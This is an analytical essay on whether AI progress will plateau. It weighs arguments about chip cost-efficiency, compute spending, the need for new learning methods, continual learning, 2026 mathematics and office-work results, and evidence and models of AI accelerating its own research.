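AI chips have nevertheless kept improving. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 rose by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI measured performance by multiplying the number of operations by the length of the numbers used, so a chip does not score higher merely by doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

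The growth came in spurts. In late 2023 the H100 offered only about a quarter more performance per dollar than its predecessor, the A100, and the average barely moved until mid-2024. The average roughly doubled once Blackwell chips arrived, though the data up to then could reasonably have been read as a stall. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Some of that came from the one-off features on Dettmers's list, but when such features add up to a 37-fold gain over a decade, they look very much like ordinary progress. His statement that performance per cost peaked around 2018 is wrong on this measure.

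He can reasonably reply that Epoch used the top speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which he distrusts because they don't account for whether memory can keep up. The same objection applies to Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin will do 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, more than three times as many as the chip before it, but that figure doesn't measure how quickly Rubin's memory can supply the data.

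Epoch AI has since published a measure that addresses this objection more directly. Its Inference Performance Index, in *Our latest work*, also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents, as measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If memory were increasingly limiting chips, capacity to run agents should have grown more slowly than arithmetic capacity. This is only one year of data, but it is evidence against the premise in the area where it looked strongest.

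### What the brain shows about physics

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on very little power. Anyone who thinks physical limits rule out AGI has to explain why machines can't do what the brain does.

Dettmers gave his explanation years before the essay, in online comments he wrote as a PhD student. He agreed that the brain packs computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any conventional computer will. Silicon that dense would overheat. Even with perfect cooling, he thought, nobody could manufacture it, since stacking a couple of extra layers of memory already produced so many faulty chips that it was barely worth doing. Building a brain from biological parts would mean understanding and assembling it protein by protein, which he considered implausible.

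This is a good argument against a silicon brain that fits inside a skull, but a data centre can be much bigger. Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1.1 gigawatts, as much power as 55 million brains. Its hardware could therefore be millions of times less efficient than a brain and still do as much computation as one.

Dettmers anticipated that reply too. He argued that because signals cannot travel faster than light and networks scale badly, a cluster of chips would lose processing power as it grew beyond a certain size. When he wrote, doubling the number of chips sometimes doubled the training time. This is the only one of his arguments that could have shown physics to be the obstacle regardless of price. It has held up poorly, since companies now train on more than 100,000 chips at once.

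In the same comments, he expected models to gain at most about two more orders of magnitude in capability from better hardware, and another one or two from networks that scale better. He didn't say how he would measure capability. If he meant training compute, and it grew fivefold a year, companies would get through the first two orders of magnitude in less than three years. He also defined AGI strictly, requiring that it not make "silly" mistakes that a competent person would avoid. He wrote that he would mostly agree with a colleague's forecast if AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average.

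The essay also argues from diet. The food available to a primate predicts how many neurons it has, and Dettmers says human brains cannot get any bigger because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two bigger brains, her own and the baby's. He concludes that digital computers are close to "the same limits". But the brain is limited by what one body can eat, whereas the owner of a data centre can buy more electricity. Brower (2025), another reader who commented on the essay, drew the opposite conclusion. He thought the gap in efficiency between brains and computers was so large that the brain must work in some quite different way that researchers have yet to discover.

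Physics sets a minimum energy for computing. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. An H100 uses roughly 100 million times as much for each 8-bit operation. Even if every operation erases a thousand bits, the chip still uses about 100,000 times the minimum. Engineers may well get stuck long before they reach Landauer's limit, because of heat, manufacturing or cost.

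### When it becomes too expensive

Dettmers writes that further improvements will become "physically infeasible", but his reasoning at that point is about rising costs. OpenAI has already shown that a larger model can be feasible and still not worth having. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) recounts that OpenAI released a huge new model in February 2025 and spoke openly about how hard it was to train. In April the company announced that it would retire the model, and in July it shut the model down.

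Better chips let companies keep expanding their computing capacity for much longer. If performance per dollar rises 1.5-fold a year, new computing capacity can grow 2.5-fold a year while spending grows about 1.7-fold. Over five years, spending would rise about 13-fold. If chips had stopped improving, the same growth in capacity would require spending to rise about 98-fold. Companies can also grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, most of which, Epoch AI notes, is not used by the leading AI developers.

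Even so, spending on compute is rising at a rate that cannot last. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and estimates that the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Three more years of that growth would take it from about $40 billion a year to $2.6 trillion. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once it does, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. These figures support Dettmers's conclusion better than his argument about chips does.

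Data is another limit. According to Our World in Data, the amount used to train notable AI systems has grown 2.7-fold a year since 2010. It also mentions predictions that useful human-made material could run out within the next few decades. Developers can generate some of the data they need, and Dettmers (2026) describes one way to do so in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*. He and his colleagues gave a model a correct program, told it that there was a bug somewhere downstream of a randomly chosen function, and recorded what it did. With 51 kinds of imaginary bug, a program with 1,000 functions yields 51,000 training examples. A smaller model trained on these records matched the model that produced them, and with enough data surpassed it on that particular program. The method makes narrow skills easier to teach, but it doesn't show that models can teach themselves to be more capable in general.

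Meanwhile, the cost of any given level of performance has been falling quickly. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) puts the fall at about 13-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 5- to 10-fold. If chips improve 1.5-fold a year, then most of the fall comes from other sources, such as better training, smaller models and more efficient software. That is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's statement that more efficient graphics chips have driven "almost all innovation in AI".

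It fits much better with another part of his essay, where he warned that if research and software brought larger gains than scaling, the big companies' hardware would become "a liability and not an asset", because small competitors could match them cheaply. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on using more expensive models. So the price of last year's abilities can fall very quickly even though each new record still costs more than the one before.

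### One year into the prediction

Dettmers published his essay on December 10, 2025, so the shorter of his two deadlines is only days away. If that deadline is right, scaling should now be coming to an end. But Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Growth in new computing capacity slowed sharply after 2023, but Epoch AI finds no statistically significant sign of a further slowdown since 2024, and any recent dip may be a lull before Rubin. Dettmers also suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau in AI progress, but the models of 2026 have gone well beyond it.

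The longer deadline is December 2027. He did not say how to measure whether he was right, but a fair test would be whether, by then, the largest training runs have stopped growing or have kept growing without improving models much. If models kept improving mainly because of better methods, he could still be right about scaling, though not about a plateau.

Electricity is the physical resource most likely to run short. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). SemiAnalysis counts 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expects 50 gigawatts to be added in 2027, so power seems unlikely to stop scaling before his second deadline. SemiAnalysis is less sure about 2028, when it sees a prolonged freeze on permits in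 Texas as the biggest risk to construction in the United States.

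## The argument that a new way of learning is needed

Dettmers expects companies to run short of affordable compute. Ilya Sutskever thinks they could have a hundred times as much and still not get what they hope for. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that such an increase would make a difference but did not believe it would transform everything. He thinks developers first have to find a better way for machines to learn. LeCun also thinks something is missing and has his own proposal for what it is. Demis Hassabis puts the chance that a big idea is still missing at about 50%.

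### What would count as a breakthrough

The claim that AI needs "a breakthrough" is hard to test, because after any advance people can argue about whether it was one. The power law for loss, $L = aC^{-b}$, suggests a usable definition. Take a technique that needs only a third of the compute for the same loss, and so works like a tripled budget:

$$L = a(3C)^{-b} = (a \cdot 3^{-b})\,C^{-b}$$

A routine improvement makes the constant in front smaller but leaves $b$ unchanged, so the next halving of the loss requires multiplying compute by as much as before. A breakthrough raises $b$, so that the same multiplication of compute reduces the loss by a larger factor, or it gives developers an ability that the old method would not have produced with any realistic amount of compute.

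The transformer passes this test. The OpenAI researchers who measured $b$ in 2020 also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design for handling text. Both predicted the opening words of a passage about equally well. Further in, the transformers kept benefiting from the extra text while the LSTMs soon stopped, and making the LSTMs larger did not close the gap.

The reasoning models of 2024 probably pass too. Letting a model write at length before it answered had helped fairly little until then, but with these models it helped a great deal in mathematics and programming. Yet they combined familiar methods, language models and reinforcement learning, and many people would call them an ordinary step. If they count as a breakthrough, the field had one two years ago, and the claim that AI needs another breakthrough is much less pessimistic than it sounds.

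Sutskever is therefore predicting that developers will not reach human-level learning or better just by extending pre-training and reinforcement learning, and will first need a change that alters what they can achieve with a given amount of compute. He would still be right if one of the big companies made that change next year.

### Sutskever's case

He begins with a problem that programmers often met when they used AI in 2025. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and it introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first. A model that did this could still score very well on hard programming tests.

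Part of Sutskever's explanation is that companies build their reinforcement learning tasks with the public tests in mind. But this explains only why test scores are high. A person who crams for a programming exam still learns a good deal about programming, and a model that generalized well would also apply what it had practised to other tasks. So Sutskever also needs the premise that models generalize badly, which he thinks is the more important part of the explanation.

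He illustrates it with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the student with 100 hours would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the student with 10,000 hours, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more. When Patel asked what made 100 hours enough for the other student, Sutskever called it the "it" factor. The analogy describes the gap well but doesn't explain it.

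He also discussed value functions, which address a different weakness, the long wait for a grade in simple reinforcement learning. A value function estimates how well an attempt is going while it is still under way. If the estimated chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when a model commits to one line of proof, the training program can penalise that decision at once. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece can tell that the move was bad without finishing the game.

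Sutskever suspects that emotions do some of this work in people. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Patel mentioned a difficulty raised in the paper on DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model. A half-finished chain of reasoning may be hard to judge, because a model can have a wrong idea and then recover. Sutskever thought this objection showed a lack of faith in deep learning.

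He said that anything developers can do with a value function they can also do without one, but more slowly. By the definition above, that makes value functions a routine improvement, though a listener could easily take them for his missing ingredient.

He cares about the ingredient that lets people learn so much from so little. He doesn't rely on LeCun's example of the teenage driver, because evolution may account for much of that ability. He remembers being keen on cars at five, and thinks he could already recognise them well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Since people learn those quickly and reliably too, he concludes that people simply have better machine learning.

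This is a good argument that a better method exists, but a weaker one that AI needs it, because a machine may reach the same ability while learning less efficiently. Needing a thousand times as many examples as a person is no great disadvantage where examples are easy to produce, as in programming exercises, but it is a severe one where they are scarce, as in learning how a particular company works. Sutskever also allows that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make their efficiency harder to copy. He says he has opinions about the underlying principle, but that competition keeps him from discussing them.

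### Back to research

Sutskever divides recent AI history into periods. From 2012 to 2020, researchers tried many ideas to see what worked. From about 2020 to 2025 they scaled, because pre-training gave companies a low-risk way to invest. They could buy more compute and data and know they would get something for it. But text is finite and compute is already very large, so he thinks the field is back in a period of research, "just with big computers".

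Sutskever argues that new ideas don't need the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition program he helped create in 2012, ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. His company had raised $3 billion, and he said its research budget was closer to its rivals' than it looked, because they spend so much on serving customers. Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. He also said the transformer convinced people because it kept working as they gave it more compute, and asked how a small company with fifty ideas would recognise the good one. Sutskever said only that proving an idea does not take the largest possible scale. The history he cites shows that small experiments can produce a great idea, but it is weaker evidence that they are enough to identify one.

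Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person 5 to 20 years after the interview, between late 2030 and 2045. Patel added that copies of such a system could learn different jobs at the same time and pool what they had learned, which people cannot do, so a single model might come to do every job in the economy without redesigning itself. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible but would not guess how rapid.

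In the meantime, he expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and the companies' models to look much alike. He added that companies could still earn stupendous revenue during such a stall, so the evidence against his prediction is continued growth in what the models can do, not growth in AI revenue.

### Learning after release

Current models lack continual learning. As Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out, this means they have no record of what a user explained in an earlier conversation. Developers can work around this by having the software save notes and reload them later. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, considers whether better notes and longer memories could ever amount to continual learning.

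Byrnes distinguishes information from knowledge. A database can store any number of facts about lasers, but a person from 30,000 BC with access to it would not understand the entries and would need years of study before he could start designing a laser rangefinder. That study would change his brain, and Byrnes wants "continual learning" to mean that kind of change.

Pre-training teaches a model to imitate text. Byrnes argues that imitating people who are learning would not, in practice, teach a model to learn as they do, and he illustrates this with a simpler case. A deep Q network is a program that learns Atari games by trial and error, adjusting its parameters after each batch of experience. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict the moves of one of these networks as it improves at Breakout over a million rounds. The developers then freeze the transformer's parameters and let it play.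 To keep improving as the original did, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of parameter changes without changing any of its own. Byrnes thinks this is infeasible, because the only workable way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it for millions of steps, and a system that does this is no longer imitating.

The longest exchange in the comments was about whether a model can build on its own ideas by writing notes. A transformer passes each word through a fixed number of layers, and within one pass later layers cannot send anything back to earlier ones. That limits how many ideas it can build on top of each other before it produces the next word. One commenter replied that each word the model writes becomes part of its input, so it could write down what it has worked out and build on that. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment,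 in which a model is trained on text that contains no linear algebra and then given linear algebra textbooks to read while it works. He predicted that it could not extend the subject, however many notes it made, because it would understand neither the textbooks nor its own notes. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning might teach models to write explanations suited to themselves. He also doubted that automating AI research would require learning a subject that deeply, since models already know the relevant fields.

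Nobody has run the experiment, and it would be hard to do cleanly. So much of modern science relies on linear algebra that a model trained without it might fail for other reasons.

Byrnes's claim is narrower than people sometimes think. He says his post does not show that language models cannot reach superintelligence. It also leaves open whether developers could add a separate program that keeps updating a model's parameters, though he doubts they could. Another commenter pointed to February 2026 work from Sakana AI in which one network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of parameter changes for another. Byrnes replied that this was still not what he meant. It is hard to see what would be missing if the changes could accumulate over years without damaging what the model already knew, but such damage is a well-known problem when developers retrain networks on new material.

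Some of the obstacles may be commercial. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that companies have little reason to build continual learning while they release a new model every few months, because each customer's copy would learn separately and have to start again at every upgrade. Another reader's point, which supports Sutskever, was that continual learning is not very useful unless the system also learns from few examples. If people need to see a task five or ten times, a system that learns a hundred times more slowly needs 500 to 1,000 demonstrations, and no employer would sit through them.

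### LeCun's world models

LeCun thinks the problem with language models starts with what they predict. A model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited. It cannot do that for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame, such as the exact movement of leaves, is unpredictable and unimportant. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description of what comes next and omits that detail.

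Engineers hide part of a video and train two networks together. An encoder $f$ turns the visible part $x$ into a list of numbers, and a predictor $g$ uses that list to guess the numbers for the hidden part $y$. Training reduces the distance

$$\lVert g(f(x)) - \bar{f}(y) \rVert$$

where $\bar{f}$ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. The copy is there to block a cheat. If one encoder produced both lists and training could adjust it freely, it could describe every scene with the same numbers, and its predictions would be perfect and useless.

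To use the system for planning, engineers train the predictor to take an action as an input too, so that it estimates how the description will change if a robot moves its arm in a certain way. They then give the robot a picture of the goal. The planning program uses the model to predict the outcomes of many sequences of actions, keeps the sequences that come closest to the goal, and searches similar sequences for better ones. The robot carries out the first action, looks again and repeats the process.

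Meta trained a version called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in a newsletter about AI, reports that a robot using the model moved objects on command without having seen those objects before. That is real generalization from little robot experience. But a million hours is more than ten times as long as a fifteen-year-old has been awake, so the system as a whole learns far less efficiently than a child. Planning with such models also works only for fairly short, specific tasks so far.

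LeCun's company, AMI, wants models that can predict the effects of actions well beyond the physical world, so that a system could break down a goal such as entering a new market into steps. It has raised over $1 billion and has no plans to earn revenue. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. The robot result came from Meta, so it is evidence for the method but not for anything AMI has added. Outsiders have even less evidence for judging Sutskever's company. He told Patel that it had made "quite good progress" in the past year but did not reveal the ideas.

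It is also unclear whether language models lack world models. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. Transformer discusses this alongside a later study of transformers trained on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York. They predicted the directions almost perfectly, but the map implied by their internal activity was full of impossible streets. Learning to predict sequences can evidently give a model a world model, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that the world model is a good one.

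### How long would a missing idea take to find?

A common reply to Sutskever and LeCun is that AI has improved through many modest changes. Even the transformer was partly built from older techniques. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten lists work on the vanishing-gradient problem from 1997, attention from 2014 and residual connections from 2015. If progress comes this way, the next breakthrough may look like a series of small improvements to the people making it, and outsiders may notice it only when the returns to compute change.

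In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new idea, but denies that this puts it far away. He applies Lindy's Law again. Transformers are nine years old, so he expects the next idea of that size in about nine years. He counts modern deep learning as sixteen years old, so he expects an idea as big as that in about sixteen. But the spread around these estimates is wide. With an exponent of 1, the chance of a new idea reaches 25% after a third of the time since the last one, which is three years for an idea on the scale of transformers and a little over five for one on the scale of deep learning. Alexander notes that this is about as soon as people who expect no new paradigm think AGI will arrive.

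The answer depends heavily on how far back researchers would have to go. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer networks of 1967, which would put the 25% point about 20 years away, and the reasoning models of 2024, which would put it eight months away. His choice is fair to LeCun and the psychologist Gary Marcus, another critic of language models, because both think the field went wrong with language models. Still, the rule supports little more than his main point, that needing a new idea is weak evidence for a long wait.

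Alexander also argues that companies won't risk much on new methods while scaling works. If it stopped working, he thinks they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had "lying around", then carry on scaling with the one that worked. Sutskever takes almost the opposite view of the industry, that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and there are now more companies than ideas.

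The search for a new method seems to have started already, while scaling is still working well. According to the publication Transformer, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs. David Silver, who led the reinforcement learning programme at Google DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build AI that learns from its own experience without imitating people. These moves weaken Alexander's claim that companies will wait, but they support his conclusion that a new method may come soon.

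A few months would be enough for only some kinds of new method. A better way of doing reinforcement learning could probably use the chips and data that companies already have. Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that current chips are designed for the calculations transformers need and might work poorly for another design. LeCun's approach also needs first-person video of ordinary activities, which is so scarce that startups pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. Companies might hope that AI systems will do the research and find the new method. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), Patel calls it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century.

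Hassabis can consistently expect AGI soon and think it quite likely that something important is missing. In January 2026 he called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and by May he was putting AGI within five years. These statements are compatible because the first is about the systems of the day and the second is a forecast. In a podcast interview quoted by Transformer, he said existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and gave a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas were still missing. Suppose that if anything is missing, it is a single idea about as big as the transformer. Alexander's rule gives that idea a 36% chance of arriving within five years. The chance that researchers would have everything they need by then is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36, or about two in three, before allowing for the time it takes to build the system. Hassabis's five years also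 reach the early part of Sutskever's range, although Hassabis runs a company that scales and Sutskever left one to do something else.

### The mathematics of 2026

In mid-2025 the best models performed like gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open research problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

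Developers trained models heavily on problems with known answers, and the models became very good at research mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the analogy of the two students. On that reading, such training should produce a competition champion who might not be much good at anything else, and people would expect the other student to have the research career.

Brute force does not explain it well either. Leech and colleagues estimated that each result took, on average, as much compute as about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through cases. Among AI results on the best-known problems, djbinder found a similar share, slightly below the share in human work.

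Byrnes's position holds up better, because it is compatible with models solving hard problems. He said that they are good at combining concepts they learned in pre-training and bad at building new ones. One reaction in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) fits this claim closely. The mathematician Roman Sauer found his favourite technique, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The solutions also used two papers that built on the technique. Sauer said he was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative. They are also combinations of published ideas. If combining existing ideas can achieve this much, the limit Byrnes describes may be real and still allow AI to do most of what people want from it.

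The model also produced results on only about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI posed. Mathematics suits current training unusually well, since a computer can check a formal proof and nearly all the relevant knowledge is in writing. Sutskever's argument was about how much practice a learner needs, and the models had vastly more than any mathematician. His premise that people learn more efficiently can still hold, but AI managed without that efficiency in mathematics, which he chose as one of his clearest examples of human superiority at learning.

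ARC-AGI 3 tests generalization more directly, because it consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. The near-perfect score OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Astra depended on the company's own software around the model. The model scored much lower with the standard software, but even that score is respectable for a system that supposedly copes badly with anything new.

### Ordinary work at Epoch AI

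The best evidence for Sutskever's view in late 2026 comes from office work. Epoch AI gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. A second round followed in November with newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task.

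Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Models with nearly the same test scores can therefore differ a great deal at real work, much as Sutskever said in 2025. He would also expect some of the models' faults. They tended to stick with their first attempt, and they rated their own output above better work by people. Sutskever thinks human value functions give people a reliable inner sense of quality, which should prevent both faults.

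The models seem much closer to doing these tasks well when judged by the average than by the pass rate. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 82%, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only about 14% of the time, so it can do most of the work and still rarely produce something an employer would accept. If the probability rose to 95%, it would meet all ten about 60% of the time. A model that fails every task may therefore be only a few ordinary improvements away from passing many of them.

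The Claude models' best score rose by 17 points between the two reports, which came out about three weeks apart. If the rounds are comparable, a routine release produced that gain without any new way of learning. One more release proves little, though, and the last few points may be the hardest to gain. This is particularly true of research tasks, where the models reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the important findings.

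Two Claude models did match a contractor at one task, analysing a data centre. A contractor, like a model, has not spent months learning how Epoch works. If models keep matching contractors but falling short of staff, they probably lack continual learning. If they soon outperform staff too, using the kind of notes and instructions they already use, it will be much harder to argue that they need continual learning for this sort of work.

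## Whether AI can speed up its own development

An AI system that can't learn on the job might still help researchers build one that can. Dettmers, Sutskever and LeCun all argue against roughly this view: current methods can automate AI research, and automated researchers will then get around any remaining obstacle, whether that is expensive chips or a missing idea. If each improvement also brought the next one sooner, the result would be an "intelligence explosion", with years of progress in months or less.

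*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a careful version of the argument. It focuses on software because new chips take years to design and manufacture, while a company can put a better model to work on the next one almost at once. The argument holds only if AI can do researchers' work, more research produces better software, returns don't fall too fast as the easy ideas run out, and a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't hold up the whole process.

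AI already does much of the work of developing AI. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

The paper also estimates how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI's chips can generate about $10^{13}$ words or word pieces a day, and a model uses around 500,000 to do a job that takes a researcher a day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the paper allows for this figure being ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models and that no chips would be set aside for customers.

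### How returns decide the outcome

Let $A$ be the quality of AI software and $I$ all the research effort that has gone into it so far. A simple model is

$$A = I^r$$

where $r$ measures the returns to research: each doubling of total effort gives $r$ doublings of software quality. Once AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. Effort then accumulates in proportion to $A$, so in suitable units $dI/dt = A$. The growth rate of the software is

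$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = r\,A^{\,1-1/r}$$

If $r$ is 1.2, the exponent is 1/6. Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{1/6}$, or about 1.12, so the next doubling takes about 11% less time. If $r$ is 0.7, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. If $r$ is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency that Chan and colleagues use. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take 28 months if $r$ is 1.2, 45 months if it is 1 and about 20 years if it is 0.7. So whether $r$ is slightly above or below 1 matters a lot to the theory, but over the first few years it matters much less than whether $r$ is near 1.

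The best-known estimates of $r$ come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. An $r$ below 1 would mean diminishing returns strong enough to prevent an explosion, and only one of the three 90% intervals (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21) excludes that. Ho and Whitfill say the debate relies on shakier data than most people realize. They measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each area, which misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields.

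Computing power also grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover. Some apparent gains from research may have been possible only because of that growth, in which case $r$ would be lower once compute stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, so the true value could be higher. $r$ cannot stay above 1 forever, since software must eventually approach physical limits.

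From these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. Their model is more general than $A = I^r$, with one parameter for how hard new ideas become to find and another, $\lambda$, for how much extra progress comes from adding researchers at a given moment. They set $\lambda$ at 1.40, the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. At that value, doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 and keeping the same $r$ lengthens the 17 months to about 23, which is still very fast.

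Google DeepMind wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that returns might be high enough for an explosion and that developers should prepare for one, although the evidence was inconclusive. The paper cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of AI reaching a high, roughly human level.

### Has the loop started?

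METR's study of Anthropic is the best public evidence that AI has sped up its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

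Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than twice the research, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more compute, and growth in compute did not speed up, so software has to supply the whole increase. If software used to contribute half of all progress, it has to advance three times as fast to double the total. If it contributed two thirds, it has to advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

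Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that software progress grows with the square root of labour. Given the uncertainty in METR's estimate, she assumes software is advancing two to three times as fast, which would require four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up ideas sooner, so she estimates a speed-up of perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement gives both figures some support, but self-reports can be too optimistic, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on the square-root assumption.

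It is harder to be sure that AI is causing the current acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI, but Anthropic redacted the reasons. The public evidence therefore can't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI in reinforcement learning.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two conclusions that people often treat as one: that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought and a co-author of Chan's paper, thinks METR's findings strongly support the first and moderately support the second. He is less sure of the second mainly because compute could become a bottleneck later, even though it has not yet stopped AI from helping. He writes that "it could still go either way". Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects automation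 to make it much faster.

### What forecasters expect

In November 2026, all the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected superhuman AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged. Lifland and colleagues started from METR's report, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This matches METR's measurement, since 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

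They then made several forecasts. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much faster AI makes them gave mid-2028. They also ran their full model, which simulates how automation feeds back into progress, and kept only the runs that showed a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

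Most of these methods depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's account of its own work, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The filtered model has a further problem. If a model made an event very unlikely, the few runs that produced it may have unusual settings, or the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any errors would undermine their main conclusions. They call their analysis of why the model missed the acceleration "highly preliminary".

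Their forecasts have also changed a great deal. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published last December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that little had changed and that the three felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later they made their largest change of the year. The group revises its views when evidence arrives, but after such quick changes its current forecast could change again.

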